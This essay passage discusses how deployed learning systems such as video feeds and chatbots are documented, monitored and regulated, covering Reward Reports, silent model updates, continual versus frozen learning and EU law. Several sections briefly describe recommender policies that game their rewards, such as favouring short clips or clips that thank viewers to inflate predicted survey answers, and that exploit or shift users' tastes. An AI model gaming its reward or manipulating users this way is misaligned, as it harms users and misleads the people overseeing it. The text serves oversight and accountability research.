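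Finally, each Oralytics patient finished after 70 days. A planned end limits how long a bad policy can affect someone and gives researchers a fixed dataset to study before they build the next version. Cursor updates Composer frequently, without a comparable pause. With an end date, researchers can also stop the prompts and keep measuring, as Google did with its post-periods, to find out whether people still brush without reminders.

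## Records and monitoring over a system's life

A commercial feed has no planned end, unlike a health trial such as Oralytics. Over several years, a company may replace the feed's model, reward and page layout many times, while the audience changes too.

A description written at launch can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. In a launch test of the made-up app with calm and heated clips, viewers who were used to calm clips would watch heated ones for 5 minutes each. Twelve weeks later, once they were used to heated clips, they would watch them for only 4. The 5-minute figure was accurate at launch, but the feed had since changed viewers' tastes.

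Companies often describe a trained model in a *Model Card*, a short document covering its intended uses and test results. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that issuing a new card with every version would not be enough. A card doesn't record why the designers chose to learn from data, what they expected to happen, or what evidence would prove them wrong. The model behind a product can also change while its public name stays the same.

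In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked how nine AI model providers handle updates to their models. Eight keep public release notes and seven publish safety measurements, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one the company tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Better labelling is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that the version hasn't changed. Even a perfect label would identify only the system, though, and would not show whether its users may have changed as well.

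### Four design choices

In their white paper on reinforcement learning policy, Gilbert and colleagues list four choices that designers should document, and pair each with a risk. Most of their examples involve self-driving cars, but designers of a video feed face the same choices.

| Choice | Question for a video feed | Associated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | Does a clip get credit for the next minute of viewing or the next six months? | Inappropriate flow of information |
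| Defining rewards | Does the feed earn points for clicks, minutes or survey answers? | Reward hacking |
| Pruning information | Which facts about viewers and clips does the policy receive? | Regulatory capture |
| Training multiple agents | Which other learning systems adapt to the feed? | Goodhart's law |

A feed optimized over a long horizon can increase its reward by predicting who is about to lose interest and intervening. To do that, it might use signs of insomnia or loneliness in a person's viewing history. This would be an inappropriate flow of information, because the person never meant to share those signs for that purpose.

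The choice of reward is the most familiar problem. A feed that earns a point for each finished clip can favour very short clips. The white paper suggests removing parts of the reward one at a time and retraining to see which part the policy exploits.

Designers leave out information to make learning easier. A feed might record minutes watched but not whether the viewer had meant to go to bed an hour earlier. If a dominant system's measurements become the only ones anyone has, a regulator of children's media, for example, would have to judge the feed by minutes watched. "Regulatory capture" refers here to this concern, although the term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees.

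Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Creators could use software that learns which titles the feed promotes, while the feed learns from the response to those titles. Both systems might adapt faster than anyone could review them. Gilbert and colleagues compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of market value.

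Pairing each choice with only one risk is too simple. In the clickbait example, a short horizon led the policy to exploit its reward, a risk the table would list under a different choice. The typology is more useful as a list of decisions to record than as a way to predict which harm will follow.

### What a Reward Report contains

A Reward Report has six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Before launch, the designers record the reward, the horizon, the alternatives they rejected, known ways to exploit the reward, and how users can contest a decision. They also list *oversight metrics*, which they monitor but leave out of the reward. For a video feed, these might include late-night viewing.

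The maintenance section sets a schedule for reviews and lists events that should prompt an earlier review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or an affected group demanding an audit. It ends with a changelog of what the designers changed, why, and what they learned.

Gilbert and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how a changelog might help. A learned policy guides self-driving cars near a motorway exit in California. In April, officials notice that the system behaves differently around diesel vehicles and start tracking them. In May, they record a large fall in diesel traffic at the exit but do nothing. In June, residents of a nearby town complain that diesel vehicles are driving through their streets. The officials check the changelog only after these complaints, and it helps them trace the problem to the policy.

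The paper also includes a report on a real chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3. Meta launched it in August 2022 and intended it to improve through users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The researchers corresponded with its designers but still had to leave important questions open. Meta had not made public how often it would retrain the model, and the team had not specified what would trigger a review. One part of the report lists users' votes among the performance metrics, while another describes the reward as based on minimising safety risk. The section on how Meta measured the reward is blank.

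The report noted that the votes might reflect only the best and worst replies, because users reacted positively to only about 4% of messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic. As of January 2023, the changelog had no updates.

MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers since 1997, provides a real example of a changed reward. It used to rank films by the rating it predicted a user would give. From version 4.0, it used

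$$0.9 \times \text{predicted rating} + 0.1 \times \text{recent popularity}$$

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. The most popular film, with a rescaled rating of 0.80, now scores 0.82 and beats the least popular film with a rating of 0.90, which scores 0.81.

The MovieLens report says that changes in taste probably come mostly from outside the site, but that its data couldn't detect the site's own influence. This limitation matters more with the new formula, because a film that the site shows more often may collect more ratings, which then raise its position.

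### A specimen entry

The following invented entry records a video feed's change from clicks to survey answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Feed 12.0 replaces 11.4 on 2 March |
| Old reward | 1 point per click |
| New reward | Predicted answer, from 1 to 5, to "Was this clip worth your time?" |
| Source of answers | The app asks after 1 view in 1,000, and 6% of viewers reply. A model predicts the other answers. |
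| Horizon | One clip, as before |
| Reason | Viewers said they regretted 30% of the clips they clicked |
| Expected effect | Regretted clips fall below 20%, and clicks fall by up to 8% |
| Evidence against the change | Regret stays the same after 12 weeks |
| Oversight metrics | Late-night viewing, range of topics, complaints, reply rate by age |
| Triggers for early review | Predicted and real answers differ by more than 0.3 points, or the reply rate falls below 3% |
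| Comparison group | 1% of viewers keep version 11.4 for a year |
| Power to halt | The head of product and the head of user safety, each acting alone |
| Next full review | 25 May |

A later entry, from the early review on 14 April, might read: "Predicted answers average 4.0 and real answers 3.6. The policy favours clips that end by thanking the viewer. The team has paused the rollout at 20% of viewers and is retraining the prediction model."

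At these rates, the app collects only 60 real answers per million views, so the policy learns mostly from a model's predictions. Writing down the expected effects in advance also makes it harder for the team to redefine success afterwards. The entry includes measures that don't depend on viewers' approval of each clip, because Bob, once influenced, would say in a survey that the conspiracy clips were well worth his time.

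### Little evidence of adoption

No major company appears to publish Reward Reports for its feed or chatbot, and no study appears to have tested whether they prevent harm. The project's website, Reward Reports, says many questions remain about where the framework applies and names no company that uses it. Nathan Lambert, one of its creators, teaches the framework in an online course from the AI company Hugging Face. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, he invites volunteers to write reports on popular systems because companies face little regulation. The blanks in the BlenderBot report show how hard such reports are to write without inside information.

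Engineers have their own reasons to keep some of the same records. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends storing the version of the reward code and each part of the reward with every logged example, so that engineers can rescore old data after a change. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also advises keeping scoring rules, prompts and thresholds under version control. These records help engineers find faults in training, but they don't show what happened to users.

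Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), one of whom helped create the framework, say in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that Reward Reports fall short of tracking performance on key metrics over time. They propose collecting users' comments continuously and sorting them by standard measures. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) develops a similar idea, modelled partly on the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. A cluster of similar bad experiences can point to a problem even though a single report proves little. According to the paper, no public system of this kind is known to be in mainstream use for AI.

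Compulsory documents can also be uninformative. Mehta and colleagues describe a Chinese filing on the "hot search" algorithm of the social network Weibo. Two scholars found the filing so general that an outsider could have guessed its contents. Mehta and colleagues also warn that environmental impact statements in the United States often ended up justifying projects instead of holding anyone to account. A changelog could fail in the same ways if its only writers and readers are the team that wants the change.

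### The case for continual learning

Good records don't settle whether a system should keep learning once people are using it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that it should, provided that it still receives a reward and is too limited to find the best policy for every situation it will encounter. They reason that no fixed policy would then remain good enough, so the best learner keeps adjusting its policy indefinitely.

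What a policy learned in training can stop matching the world for four reasons. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter a user's tastes. Conditions also change independently, through seasons, worn parts or new regulations. The designers' goals change, and situations come up that nobody included in training. A policy retrained only when its performance drops gets steadily worse, recovers after retraining, and then gets worse again. In a small simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a fixed policy failed, while one that kept learning continued to work.

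Their main commercial example, besides Cursor's Tab, is the taxi service Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that learns from each match between driver and rider. The system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened pickup times. But Behdin and colleagues don't report a comparison between either company's system and a frozen copy, so the gains may come partly from better models or rewards. The pendulum example includes that comparison but doesn't involve people whose preferences the system could influence.

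### The case for freezing and reviewing

A company can test a frozen policy at length and know that users will get the version it tested. If a policy keeps updating on users' reactions, it can learn a new way to influence them after the last review. Health trials like Oralytics let the policy change but fix the learning method and limit the probabilities of choosing each action. Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce about 34 versions of Composer a week.

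Automatic tests can check that many versions, but small losses may add up. Suppose each version passes if it is no more than 1% worse than the one before on some measure of users' interests. After 34 updates, the measure could have fallen by

$$1 - 0.99^{34} \approx 29\%$$

without a single failed test. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference would catch this, as long as the company measures the right thing.

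Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't safe either, because it gets worse until someone intervenes. For example, a feed that stopped learning in March may not recognise a scam that appears in April. Freezing also doesn't stop the existing policy from influencing people, or guarantee that tests will detect the influence. The targeted assistant trained by Williams and colleagues scored almost the same as the original on standard tests.

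The disagreement depends largely on whether the reward can be trusted. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where it can, but they count click-through rates as reliable feedback. A completed Lyft journey is good evidence that the passenger got where she wanted to go, because the matching system didn't create her wish to get there. A click on a feed, however, may reflect a taste the feed created. Their first reason for continual learning is that recommendations change people's tastes. This is also a reason for caution, because a learner that follows the changed tastes may strengthen them.

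### Staged updates and comparison groups

A company could let a feed learn about new clips and scams every day but require a review before changing the reward or horizon. It could also release each version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Staging limits the damage from obvious faults, which may be enough for a broken booking tool. It won't reveal a slow change in users' tastes unless the early stages last for months, as in the example of the made-up app.

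Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy ready and using *switchback tests*, which alternate between two policies and compare the results. These tests suit taxis better than feeds because drivers soon move on from wherever the last policy sent them. Viewers carry their habits from one period into the next, so each policy's results would include the other's effects.

A long-running comparison group, like Facebook's holdout group or the one in the specimen entry, avoids this problem. The group can be small. The effect on polarisation in Stray and colleagues' experiment was about 0.03 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of that size four times out of five takes roughly 17,400 survey answers per group. On a platform with 100 million users, a 1% group with a 6% reply rate would supply 60,000 answers. The company would still have to give this group security fixes, and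 the comparison would miss any changes that reach both groups, such as creators making different clips.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action when a model changes after release. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require new safety tests, a measurable drift in answers to fixed prompts would require updated documents, and a change to a part such as a filter or hidden instruction would require a public log entry. They acknowledge that companies could keep the answers to those prompts stable while other answers drift. All three triggers respond to changes in the system, and OpenAI's revised launch rules similarly concern the model's behaviour before release. A feed would also need a trigger for changes in its users, such as a growing gap between them and a comparison group.

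### What European law requires

Two European Union laws bear directly on these systems. Article 5 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers only techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2025. A separate ban covers the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. A gullible user wouldn't clearly fall into any of those groups.

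To prove a breach, a regulator would need more than an influence incentive. It would need evidence of the technique, probably from the system's outputs and training records, and a comparison showing what people would have decided without it. It would also need evidence of impaired judgment and significant harm. The X experiment provides the comparison for political opinions, but it didn't measure impaired judgment or significant harm. The words "aim or effect" mean that a company need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour, but "purposefully manipulative" is harder to apply to a technique that a system learned by itself.

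The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Each assessment must consider how recommenders contribute to harms such as damage to mental well-being or elections. These platforms must also reduce the risks they find, undergo yearly independent audits, and offer a recommender option that isn't based on profiling. They must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years.

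To assess a feed's influence convincingly, researchers would need to measure users over time and have a comparison group, since a description of the algorithm can't show how it affected them. The Act also lets approved researchers request data from these platforms to study systemic risks. To separate a feed's influence from people's existing tastes, they would need to know which version each person had, what reward it was trained on, what it showed them, and the probability of showing each item. If the platform never randomised anything or didn't record the probabilities, its logs may not be enough, and the Act doesn't entitle researchers to make it run an experiment.
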